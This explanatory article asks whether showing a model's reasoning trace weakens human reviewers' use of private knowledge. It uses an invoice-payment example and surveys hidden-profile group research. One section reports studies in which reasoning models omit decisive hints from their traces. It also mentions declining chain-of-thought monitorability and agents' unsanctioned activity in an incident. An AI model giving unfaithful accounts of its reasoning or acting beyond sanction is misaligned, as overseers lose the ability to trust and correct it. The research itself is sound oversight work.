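# Does showing a model's reasoning suppress what human reviewers know and notice?

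## What human reviewers see, and what only they can add

In human review, a person approves, corrects or rejects an AI system's work before anyone acts on it. It is a safeguard for cases where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Many of the systems under review are now reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer who can see the trace has far more to go on than the answer, and may make better decisions as a result. But reviewers contribute both by knowing things the model doesn't and by checking its work, and reading the trace could weaken either contribution.

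### One review, step by step

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to handle its bills. A supplier sends an invoice for 26 office chairs. The agent receives the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details. It writes out its reasoning as it compares the documents, then proposes paying the supplier $2,800. The proposal goes to a reviewer in the finance department, who can approve the payment, correct the amount or reject it.

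Two things are wrong with this payment. First, 26 chairs at $95 each come to $2,470, but the supplier swapped two digits and printed $2,740 before adding $60 for delivery. The company owes at most $2,530, and the agent copied the wrong figure into its reasoning. Second, nine of the chairs reportedly arrived broken, and the company is disputing the delivery. The reviewer knows this only because the warehouse manager phoned that morning. Nobody has entered it in the system, so the delivery record still shows 26 chairs in good order.

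Anyone with the invoice and a calculator can find the swapped digits. The reviewer and the model both have the quantity and the unit price, so the reviewer's contribution here is error detection. People usually want this kind of check to be independent, because a reviewer who multiplies 26 by 95 afresh will almost certainly catch the slip, while one who reads "26 chairs at $95 come to $2,740" and nods hasn't checked the sum. Other checkers, such as a spreadsheet formula or a second model, could do the same job, so this part of the reviewer's value should shrink as the tools get better.

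The phone call is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the reviewer has and the model lacks. A much stronger model with the same files would get the multiplication right but still propose paying for nine broken chairs. For the call to affect the decision, the reviewer has to remember it while looking at the approval screen, connect it with this invoice, and give it more weight than a tidy record of a completed delivery. A reviewer who checks every figure carefully can still fail at any of these steps.

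Experiments on review often test only how well people check the reasoning they are shown. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted two kinds of error in model-written reasoning: wrong calculations, and premises that contradict the problem or an earlier step. The swapped digits would fit the first kind, but the broken chairs fit neither because nothing on the page contradicts the delivery record. A reviewer could score perfectly on such a test and still miss the broken chairs and pay the supplier in full.

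### Four displays, and which ones providers offer

What the reviewer sees beside the proposal depends on how someone built the approval screen. There are four basic options.

| Display | What it is | What the invoice reviewer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The proposal and nothing else | Pay $2,800. |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the trace | Compared the invoice with the order and the delivery record. Amounts agree. |
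| Full trace | The text the model wrote before answering | Several hundred words, among them the line "26 chairs at $95 come to $2,740" |
| Post-hoc explanation | A justification that a model writes once the answer exists | Payment is due because the goods arrived and the price matches the order. |

Only the full trace in this example contains the faulty multiplication. A reviewer shown any of the other three displays would have to go back to the invoice to find the error. A trace may also include second thoughts and dead ends, because the model writes it while still working on the case. A post-hoc explanation starts from a settled conclusion and can be written purely to defend it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested all four displays in one experiment on exam problems, and its post-hoc explanations were written this way,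 to argue that the answer was correct. The four categories are coarse. Lim and colleagues distinguish the trace from the form in which people see it, since the same reasoning can appear as running text, a plan or a list of subproblems.

In late 2026 the big American AI companies do not give ordinary customers the full trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no display setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they have to request it. Another option, still in beta, omits the summary and returns only the short progress notes that some models write between the steps of a task. OpenAI, whose guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, also withholds the raw text and gives a summary only to developers who opt in. Google's guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series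 describes the same pattern.

By contrast, models from two Chinese developers can return their reasoning in a separate field next to the answer. Moonshot AI's *Use Thinking Models* describes this for the company's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes it for the V4 models.

The American companies used to show more of their models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Neither reason concerns whether a trace helps or hurts the person who has to approve a payment.

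The developer who builds the approval tool controls all these settings. If the developer keeps the defaults on a current Claude, GPT or Gemini 3 model, the reviewer sees only the answer, including any justification the model puts in it. Experiments that show people full traces therefore apply directly to someone reviewing the work of Kimi or DeepSeek, but less directly to someone reviewing Claude or GPT, who sees a related but different text.

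### The case for showing the reasoning

A reviewer who sees only "Pay $2,800" can find that the amount is wrong but not where the agent went wrong. With the trace, the reviewer can point to the line with the mistake, which makes the correction quicker and shows the agent's maintainers that it accepts printed subtotals without multiplying. Developers made much the same argument when Google hid the raw reasoning of its Gemini models. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that users on the company's forum called the removal a "massive regression", and describes the trace as a debugging tool that showed where a model's logic had gone wrong.

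The other argument is that stored traces help with audits. If someone asks six months later why the company paid, the trace shows which documents the agent compared and what it made of them. Davies and Bearman consider monitoring reasoning one of the most effective ways to oversee current AI systems. They cite a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught the agents' unsanctioned activity had it been running. This is good evidence that traces can reveal misconduct to a system built to look for it, but weaker evidence that they would reveal it to a finance clerk with forty invoices to get through.

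Both arguments depend on a person being able to read the trace. People often can, but Davies and Bearman describe models drifting into wording that is hard for people to follow, and OpenAI recently published "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from its agents' reasoning. When the raw text is that hard to read, a summary may be the only version a reviewer can use.

### What a trace can leave out

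A trace can be readable and still omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful when it accurately reflects the factors behind the output (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

The best-known test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

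In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. Whenever the model switched to that option, a second model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The trace did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Scoring the same answers differently gave 82.6% overall. The exact rate therefore means little outside the particular test, but even on the higher figures, traces left out a decisive influence in a sizeable minority of cases.

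Models left out some influences more often than others. They acknowledged an expert's supposed opinion in 53.9% of the cases where it had swayed them, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. An accounts agent, for example, might read in a supplier's email that the finance director has already agreed to a payment, lean towards paying because of it, and write only about purchase orders in its trace. Young also ran a rougher keyword count, which found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. If that gap holds elsewhere, a reviewer who sees only the answer and the justification included in it will miss influences that the trace would have shown.

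Newer work has not removed the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. But it also cites some evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the task. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an observer can judge a model's conduct from its trace.

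All this weakens the case for audit most, because an auditor wants to know why the agent acted as it did. Faithfulness matters less for finding errors. A reviewer can see that 26 times 95 is not 2,740 whether or not that line of the trace helped produce the proposal. Faithfulness hardly matters for private information, because even a completely faithful trace would contain nothing about the phone call.

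### The worry, and two terms for it

When reviewers are shown a model's reasoning, a fluent argument may replace their own. The agent's trace covers the order, the delivery record and the bank details. The reviewer finds each item as described, and the case feels closed. The trace doesn't mention the broken chairs, so nothing in it prompts the reviewer to think of them. Groups of people similarly tend to discuss what everyone knows and pass over what only one member knows. Lim and colleagues raise a related concern that a neat structure can obscure errors, or raise trust without leading anyone to verify more.

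Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a value or answer seen earlier. Suppose the reviewer, without seeing any other estimate, would have valued the usable chairs and their delivery at about $1,700. After reading a confident case for $2,800, the same reviewer might settle on $2,300. Anchoring can improve a judgment when the earlier answer is right.

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Anchoring can cause it, but so can fatigue, when a reviewer approves everything without reading it. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which means flagging an error in correct output. A fair test has to count both mistakes, because if it counted only overreliance, the most suspicious reviewer would always score best.

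Measures that sound alike can give very different results. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. An overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. If an agent handles 100 invoices and gets five wrong, and the reviewer approves all 100, false trust is 5% and overreliance is 100%. False trust stays low when a model is very accurate, however careless the reviewer is, so Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their experiment wrong.

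Even a good overreliance rate combines the reviewer's two contributions. Approving the $2,800 counts as one wrong acceptance whether the reviewer missed the swapped digits, forgot the phone call, or both. Crowding out is a fall in reviewers' use of private information caused by showing them the model's reasoning. To detect it, an experimenter has to give reviewers a fact the model lacks, show the reasoning to only some of them, and compare how often each group uses the fact in its decisions.

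## Why groups overlook facts that only one member knows

Since the 1980s, psychologists have given one member of a group a fact the others lack and observed whether it affects the group's decision. In their experiments, most groups decide as if that fact didn't exist, even though a committee should do better than any one of its members because each can bring knowledge the others don't have. Some of the causes arise only when people talk to each other, but others affect people thinking on their own, so they could also affect a reviewer who works alone.

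### How to build a hidden profile

Suppose three people have to choose between options A and B. Eleven equally convincing facts bear on the choice, seven for A and four for B. Anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes several ways of distributing these facts among the three members before they meet. In the hardest case for the group, everyone gets all four facts for B but only one shared fact for A. Each member also gets two of the other six facts for A, which nobody else sees.

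| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 against 4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 against 4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 against 4 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 7 against 4 |

Each member arrives with four reasons for B and three for A, so each prefers B and finds that the other two agree. If they read their lists aloud, each would hear four new facts for A and none for B, because all three already know the same facts for B. A task like this, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling the facts that each holds privately, is called a hidden profile. Stasser coined the name in 1988, according to Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*.

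Overlooking private facts makes a group miss its best option only when those facts would overturn what the members already think, which is also when a meeting has the most to offer over a quick vote. Stasser and Titus also describe a distribution of the same eleven facts in which each member gets three for A and two for B. Nine of the eleven are still private, but everyone leans towards A from the start, so the group will choose A even if nobody says anything useful. Psychologists call this a manifest profile.

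The "best" option here means the one with the most support from all the facts the members hold between them. Stasser and Titus avoid calling it the correct option because a real group may lack an important fact altogether.

### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus tested this with 228 students at Miami University, who met in groups of four as a mock political caucus. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 items about each candidate, covering his background and his views on matters such as dorm visiting hours and local drinking rules. Other students had already rated how desirable and important each item was, and the researchers used those ratings to make Candidate A the best. He had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

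In some groups, all four members read everything. In the others, each member read ten items about each candidate, eight that everyone had and two that nobody else had. The researchers split the items to hide A's merits. Every member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. In one version, everyone also saw all of B's good points and just one of his bad ones, so that the group would start out agreeing on B. In the other, two members read items that favored B and two read items that favored C, so that the group would start out divided. In both versions, the four members together held all 48 items.

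The students studied their sheets, marked a private preference, handed the sheets in and wrote down everything they could remember. Then they met and decided. The instructions had warned them that the others might have information they lacked.

| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after it | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% (15 of 18) |
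| Partial sheets, all favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% (5 of 21) |
| Partial sheets, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% (2 of 17) |

Discussion helped the students who had read everything. It could also have corrected the false picture among those with partial sheets, but their support for A fell slightly, and in the groups that started out agreeing on B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Groups that started out divided did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected argument to bring out more facts. Later researchers found more benefit from dissent.

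Most groups chose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion. When at least three of the four members agreed beforehand, the group chose their candidate in 30 of 31 cases. Seven groups with partial sheets chose A, but each had at least two members who already preferred A. There is little evidence that any group arrived at A by combining its members' facts.

The memory tests fit this account. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial sheets remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read before they met. Their recall of the winner's bad points, which their colleagues could have told them about, did not rise significantly.

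### How well the finding has held up

Students choosing between invented candidates are weak evidence about committees in general, but the finding has been replicated many times. Brodbeck and colleagues reviewed two decades of research on groups given no special help and found that most success rates were between 0% and 30%. The tasks included hiring, economic decisions, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, and some participants were experienced practitioners.

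A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod statistically combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Lu and colleagues also found that teams communicating by computer shared private facts and made decisions about as well as teams in the same room, according to *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on how children's heart specialists hold case meetings. The same article cites a study in which clinical teams misdiagnosed hidden-profile cases significantly more often than control cases.

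The newest test is *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026). Groups of three used text chat to choose among candidates for a university post. For each candidate, a member saw four attributes that everyone saw and two that no one else did. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, and each member's sheet pointed to a different person. Of the 46 groups that worked without help, 15 (32.6%) chose the best candidate, about what they would have scored by choosing at random. On average, these groups mentioned only 1.7 of the best candidate's six private attributes.

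This success rate isn't strictly comparable with the older ones, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. A two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. But the count of private attributes doesn't depend on how they scored the votes, and it shows the old pattern fairly clearly. The study's main aim was to test a language model as a facilitator, and groups did better with its help.

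### Why shared facts come up more often

Part of the explanation is plain arithmetic. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The fact stays out of the discussion only if every holder fails to mention it. One holder fails with probability 1 − p, so n holders all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fact surfaces is therefore

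1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member independently mentions a fact they know with probability p = 0.4, a fact known to one member comes up with probability 0.40, and a fact known to three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The shared fact is almost twice as likely to come up, even if nobody is biased, lazy or secretive.

In the three-person example above, the group can expect to hear 4 × 0.78, or about 3.1, of the facts for B. For A, it can expect to hear 0.78 + 6 × 0.4, or about 3.2, where 0.78 comes from the one shared fact and 6 × 0.4 from the six private ones. Seven facts favor A and only four favor B, but the group hears about the same number for each on average. The chance that it hears all seven facts for A is roughly one in 300. If p falls below about 0.38, the group can expect to hear more facts for B than for A.

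Stasser and Titus described this bias and a second one, toward facts that support what members already prefer. People recall such facts more readily, and they tend to treat a discussion as a debate in which they should argue their side. In a hidden profile both biases favor B, because the members prefer B and their shared facts support it.

Shared facts should lose some of their advantage as a meeting goes on. Brodbeck and colleagues describe an extension of the model by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys in which the group gradually uses up its stock of shared facts, so that each new fact is more likely to be a private one. Later observations support this. A group that votes after five minutes stops before this shift happens. Groups also return to shared facts more than to private ones after someone has raised them, so a private fact may be mentioned once and then dropped.

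Groups that bring out more of their members' private facts tend to make better decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two correlations from the 2012 meta-analysis. How much of its private information a group pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which is large for psychology. How much of its discussion focused on private facts correlated at only 0.25. Mentioning a private fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on it. But these correlations don't show that sharing improves decisions, because a careful group might both share more and decide better.

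The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because members can add what they hear to what they have already read. Member X starts with three facts for A and four for B, and could hear four more facts for A from Y and Z. Hearing two of them would give X five facts for A against four for B. With p = 0.4, X hears at least two with probability 0.52 and exactly one, which makes a tie, with probability 0.35. So about half the members should leave the meeting in favour of A, and only about one in eight should still have more reasons for B. In the 1985 study, hardly anyone switched to A. Either people mention far fewer facts than this, or they forget what they knew, or they give the new facts too little weight.

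### What members forget

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, reran the 1985 task with ratings instead of descriptions. Each positive rating of the chosen candidate earned every group member a dollar, and each negative one cost them 50 cents. When the students had to hand in their sheets before the discussion, as in 1985, the groups chose the best candidate in 2 of 18 decisions. When they could keep the sheets, they chose the best candidate in all 12.

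The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice could have contributed. But practice seems unlikely to explain much, because success didn't improve steadily over five rounds in a second experiment where every round relied on memory.

Lightle and colleagues calculated how much the students would have had to remember to choose correctly. Let p be the chance that a member recalls an item, and let q = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ be the chance that at least one of four members recalls an item they all read. In one round, A had eight private positive ratings and four shared negative ones, for an expected value of 8p − 2q dollars. B had four shared positive ratings and four private negative ones, for an expected value of 4q − 2p. A has the higher expected value only when 10p > 6q, which requires p to be above 0.58. The students' actual recall averaged 33%, so they would usually have chosen wrongly even if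 they had told each other everything they remembered.

The second experiment reduced the load to seven characteristics per candidate, of which each member saw four. Recall rose to 85%. By the same kind of calculation, the groups should have succeeded 78% of the time, but they succeeded only 35% of the time. Lightle and colleagues attribute most of the gap to false memories. Members got about 13% of the items wrong. When one member misremembers a rating that everyone saw, the other three can correct it, but nobody can correct a rating that only that member saw. The facts that would lead the group to choose A are the private ones, so the uncorrected errors work against A. Lightle and colleagues think false memories also help explain why groups spend so much time on facts everyone knows, since members who remember a shared fact differently have to work out who is right.

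Forgetting therefore explains a good deal, and it may explain nearly everything in the dollar version of the task. But it can't explain why people still chose badly in experiments where they had every fact in writing.

### Learning what the others prefer

Many meetings begin with everyone saying what they think. Brodbeck and colleagues call the result a negotiation focus, in which members trade opinions until a majority emerges and exchange few facts. They cite work by Gigone and Hastie, whose groups took an average of 56 minutes to make 36 decisions. Gigone and Hastie concluded that the members combined their opinions and "paid little attention to anything else".

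A group in a hurry might skip the facts for lack of time. But Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, found that learning other members' opinions is harmful in itself. In three of their four experiments, they gave some participants made-up preferences, supposedly from their fellow group members, and gave others none. Nicholson and colleagues report success rates of 28% for people who learned the preferences and 61% for people who didn't. The gap appeared even when one of the made-up preferences was for the right candidate, which should have been a useful hint.

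In the fourth experiment, real groups of three talked face to face. Groups that first exchanged facts about the options solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that first exchanged preferences.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt traced the effect to attention. People who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that participants were defending their own position and that the preferences gave them more to remember. The attention account is less certain than the effect itself because it rests on a statistical link between how closely people attended and how well they chose. It is plausible, though, since someone who has heard three verdicts may feel that the case is mostly decided and read the evidence less carefully.

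Agreement can also change how people judge the facts they do read. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011), 120 students chose between two applicants for a travel agency job. They sat together in groups of four and expected a discussion that never took place. After each student had picked a favourite, the experimenter told some that two of the other three agreed, some that all three disagreed, and the rest nothing. Each student then read three more sheets, supposedly from the other group members. Each sheet gave three new facts against the student's favourite and one in favour, so the full set of facts always pointed to the other applicant.

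Students who believed they were in the majority discounted the new, unwelcome facts more than students who believed they were alone in their opinion, and they were less likely to choose the better applicant. The false report of agreement did not affect how students judged facts they had already considered.

### Sticking with a first preference

People can make the wrong choice on their own, without hearing what others think. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested people individually. Each participant read partial information about some job candidates, named a favourite, and then read the transcript of an invented discussion. The speakers mentioned every fact but reached no decision, so participants had all the information and no majority to follow. Most participants who had started with misleading information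 still failed to pick the best candidate.

Participants had also rated each fact's importance and accuracy, and how strongly it counted for or against the candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice more highly than facts that contradicted it, and this difference statistically accounted for their tendency to keep that choice. Psychologists call this the individual preference effect.

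People can discount unwelcome evidence even when their pride isn't hurt and they are sincerely trying to be careful. They accept a fact that fits what they believe without much thought, but look harder at one that clashes with it. That closer look turns up weaknesses, because most facts about a job candidate have some.

The 2003 design was flawed because whenever a speaker in the transcript mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too, and confirmation makes a fact more credible. Participants may have been following the confirmed facts, with little influence from their first choice. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated these two influences in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*. They gave 90 students partial information about three applicants for a professorship, which steered some students towards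 A, the best applicant, some towards B and some towards C. Everyone then read the same facts in a transcript where the confirmed ones favoured B.

Confirmation should have drawn the students who had started with C to B, and the full evidence should have drawn them to A, but 58% stayed with C. Only 23% switched to A, and 19% switched to B. Among the students who had started with B, 58% also kept their choice. Some applicants' facts may have been more persuasive than others', so the researchers rotated the items in their next experiment to rule this out.

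That experiment dropped the transcript as well and presented the facts in three bulleted lists. Some participants saw one list, chose a candidate, and then received the other two before choosing again. Others received the same three lists together and chose once. Faulmüller and colleagues also tested real groups on the same material.

| How participants received the facts | Chose the best candidate |
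|---|---|
| One misleading list, a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% (4 of 16 people) |
| All three lists together, one choice | 78% (14 of 18 people) |
| One complete list | 87% (13 of 15 people) |
| One list per member, a first choice, then discussion in threes | 7% (1 of 15 groups) |
| One complete list per member, a first choice, then discussion in threes | 100% (5 of 5 groups) |

The drop from 78% to 25% is striking because both sets of people ended up with identical lists. Those who did badly had formed a preference before they saw the rest. The experimenter had also called their first list "your information", and people tend to rate their own information more highly, so some of the drop may come from that label. The samples are small, so the exact percentages could easily change, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

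Faulmüller and colleagues then asked how groups would do if the individual preference effect were their only problem. Suppose three people have exchanged every fact, and each has a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate. If one member who recognises the best candidate can always persuade the other two, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Even with this ideal discussion, a group whose members had already made up their minds would fail about two times in five. If the group decides by majority instead, at least two members have to recognise the best candidate, and the probability of success falls to 16%. The real groups' 7% was not significantly different from that 16%.

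This seems to conflict with the 12 successes out of 12 that Lightle and colleagues recorded when students kept their sheets, because those students had also named a favourite before the discussion. The most likely reason for the difference is that every item in the dollar version had a fixed price, and people can discount an unwelcome fact only if its weight is open to interpretation. In the professorship task, readers had to decide for themselves how much it mattered that the candidate "does not allow interruptions of any kind during lectures". This explanation fits Rothmund and colleagues' finding that telling students the task had a demonstrably right answer reduced their bias, although only when they knew nothing of the others' preferences.

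Repetition adds to the problem. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen alone to recordings about four applicants for a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, while B had three of each. One version repeated B's good points until listeners had heard seven mentions of them, and repeated D's bad points but not his good ones. People who got the descriptions without repeats rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at about 46. With the repeats, B scored 56 and D 55. Warning listeners to ignore repetition didn't help, as they rated B at 60 and D at 55.

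In that experiment, a different voice delivered each repeat, so a listener might have taken it for independent confirmation. In a second experiment, the same speaker did the repeating. D kept his lead this time, but B still scored about 11 points higher than without repeats. Real groups keep returning to their shared facts, so those facts probably gain weight just from being repeated.

### Do members hold facts back on purpose?

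All this assumes that members want the group to choose well but go about it badly. *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, a review of hidden-profile research, questions that assumption and considers the experiments in light of competition between members. In an office, someone might keep a fact to themselves because it could damage a candidate they like, or because they gain from being the only one who knows it. Their silence looks the same as if they had forgotten to mention it.

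The official investigation of the September 11 attacks, cited by Córdova and colleagues, found that several American agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from putting the clues together. Competition can also affect what people do with facts they receive. In a 2009 study by Toma and Butera, cited by Faulmüller and colleagues, members who were competing were more reluctant to give up their first preference than members who were cooperating.

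However, deliberate withholding can't explain the main laboratory results. Lightle and colleagues paid every member of a group for choosing the best candidate, so nobody had a reason to keep quiet, but their groups still failed 16 times out of 18 when they worked from memory. Nobody could withhold anything from the people who read complete transcripts or lists. Withholding is better seen as an additional cause, which most of these experiments excluded by giving participants nothing to gain from silence. Groups with rivalries and careers at stake may therefore use even less of what their members know than the students did.

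## From a discussing group to one reviewer and one model

A reviewer working alone with a model has no rival to hide facts from and no colleague to win over, so many of the problems that occur in meetings can't arise. Brodbeck and colleagues sort the failings of groups into three kinds: members negotiate opinions when they should be exchanging facts, the discussion favours facts that everyone knows, and each member judges some facts more favourably than others. The first two require at least two people, so the third, biased judgment, is the most likely to affect a lone reviewer. A reasoning trace complicates this, because reading one is a little like listening to a colleague.

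### What a trace has in common with a discussion

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had people play hiring managers advised by a model. Participants and the model both received each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In half the rounds, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which the model never had.

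One of the traces in that experiment concerns a candidate with the lowest education rating and middling experience. It opens with a better-educated applicant who had the same experience and wasn't hired, and by the second sentence it describes this candidate as "difficult to justify hiring". Two more paragraphs go over education and experience from other angles, and the last line gives the decision, with no mention of personality fit anywhere in the trace.

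Chen and colleagues condensed this text from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a prompt that asked for three supporting reasons and put the decision last, so raw traces may wander more. But even with the decision at the end, a reader can tell almost at once which way the text is going.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who know their colleagues' preferences give less attention to the facts that follow. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that this happened even when participants only read written material. A reviewer who starts from "Pay $2,800" might likewise skim the delivery record. But the reviewer learns that preference from the answer alone, so this mechanism predicts harm from showing any recommendation too early. It can't by itself explain why adding the reasoning would make things worse.

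The trace also dwells on facts that the reviewer and the model both have. In a group, a fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than one that everybody knows. Here only the model writes the trace, so the phone call about the broken chairs, which only the reviewer knows about, can't come up. The delivery record, which both have, will almost certainly appear, perhaps several times. The hiring trace mentions the candidate's middling experience in all three of its main paragraphs. Fiedler and colleagues found that such repetition can add weight to a fact even when it all comes from one speaker.

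People also trust a fact more when somebody confirms it. Brodbeck and colleagues point out that others can't confirm a private fact unless it comes with its own proof, as courtroom evidence does. A photograph of nine broken chairs would be proof, but a remembered phone call wouldn't. As the trace goes through the order, the delivery record and the bank details, it seems to confirm each one. But it adds no real support to the delivery record, because the model only read the same record.

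In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) analysed 29 teams of five who used text chat to solve an invented art theft. Each player had one shared clue and one private clue. About 66% of players named the right culprit, while a program that mathematically combined the same messages got up to 77%, so the chat contained more useful information than the players extracted from it. The players gave too little weight to ambiguous clues in particular. Westby and Riedl also cite earlier work showing that people credit others with their own knowledge, and so assume that others already know a private fact. The finance reviewer could easily make this mistake by assuming that, because warehouse staff know about the chairs and the agent has the warehouse's records, the agent has taken the damage into account.

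A trace written in running prose may make all this harder, because it leaves the reader to organise the facts. Faulmüller and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people solved fewer hidden profiles when they only read the transcript of a discussion than when they listed and organised its facts as they went along.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that every member of a hidden-profile group lacks facts that the others hold, while the finance reviewer has the information from the phone call and can open every document the agent read. Nobody needs to tell the reviewer anything, so strictly speaking this isn't a hidden profile. The reviewer is closer to the participants in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment who received all three lists together and mostly chose the best candidate, which is a good reason to expect reviewers to do much better than groups.

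A reviewer working with a model is more like a discussing group when the model has been given something the reviewer hasn't read, such as a 90-page supply contract. Each then has facts the other lacks, and the trace may be the reviewer's only practical way to learn the facts the model has. Hiding the trace would prevent this sharing of facts, which groups already do badly.

A reviewer also faces less pressure to agree. Brodbeck and colleagues distinguish people who conform to win approval from people who change their minds because they have learned something. A reviewer who overrules a model doesn't risk being shunned by it. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that group members favour common knowledge partly because colleagues rate them as more capable when they mention it. Leaders and experts need that credit less, and they bring up more private facts. The reviewer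 has no such audience and makes the final decision, so a well-informed reviewer doesn't have to persuade anybody. A company could restore the pressure, for example by letting reviewers approve with one click but making them justify every rejection to a manager.

The reviewer also doesn't have to take somebody else's word for the private fact. People tend to trust their own information more, and *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) found this even where distrust made little sense. Participants worked in pairs and drew balls from an urn. They gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out. If reviewers treat a model like this partner, they will rely too much on the phone call and too little on the documents, the reverse of crowding out. But the draws came without an argument, and drawing balls takes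 no expertise, so a fluent trace from a model with a good record may be harder to discount.

A trace might even help the reviewer remember. Brodbeck and colleagues note that talking about shared facts can jog people's memories. A line such as "the delivery record shows 26 chairs in good order" could easily remind the reviewer of the phone call, even though the trace can't include it. A screen that shows only "Pay $2,800" offers no such reminder. In a meeting, a colleague might also ask whether anything went wrong with the delivery. A trace usually contains no questions for the reviewer, so any reminder it provides is accidental.

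### Which mechanisms could still operate

| Mechanism | Could it affect a lone reviewer? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to agree | Only if the workplace creates it | The model's disagreement alone has little effect |
| Learning a preference early | Yes, even from the answer alone | Reviewers who see any recommendation first study the documents less |
| Repetition and confirmation of shared facts | Yes | Long, repetitive traces do more harm than short ones |
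| Judging facts by a first preference | Yes | The phone call counts for more if it came before the trace than if it came after |
| Assuming that the model already knows | Yes | Telling reviewers what the model lacked helps them |
| Trusting one's own facts more | Yes | The phone call gets too much weight, with or without the trace |
| Reminders | Yes | A trace that discusses the delivery makes reviewers more likely to use the call |

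Several of these predictions conflict, so research on groups can't settle whether showing a trace does harm on balance. But it suggests that if a trace does more harm than the answer alone, this is most likely because the trace repeats and seems to confirm the shared facts, or because it leads the reviewer to adopt the model's preference.

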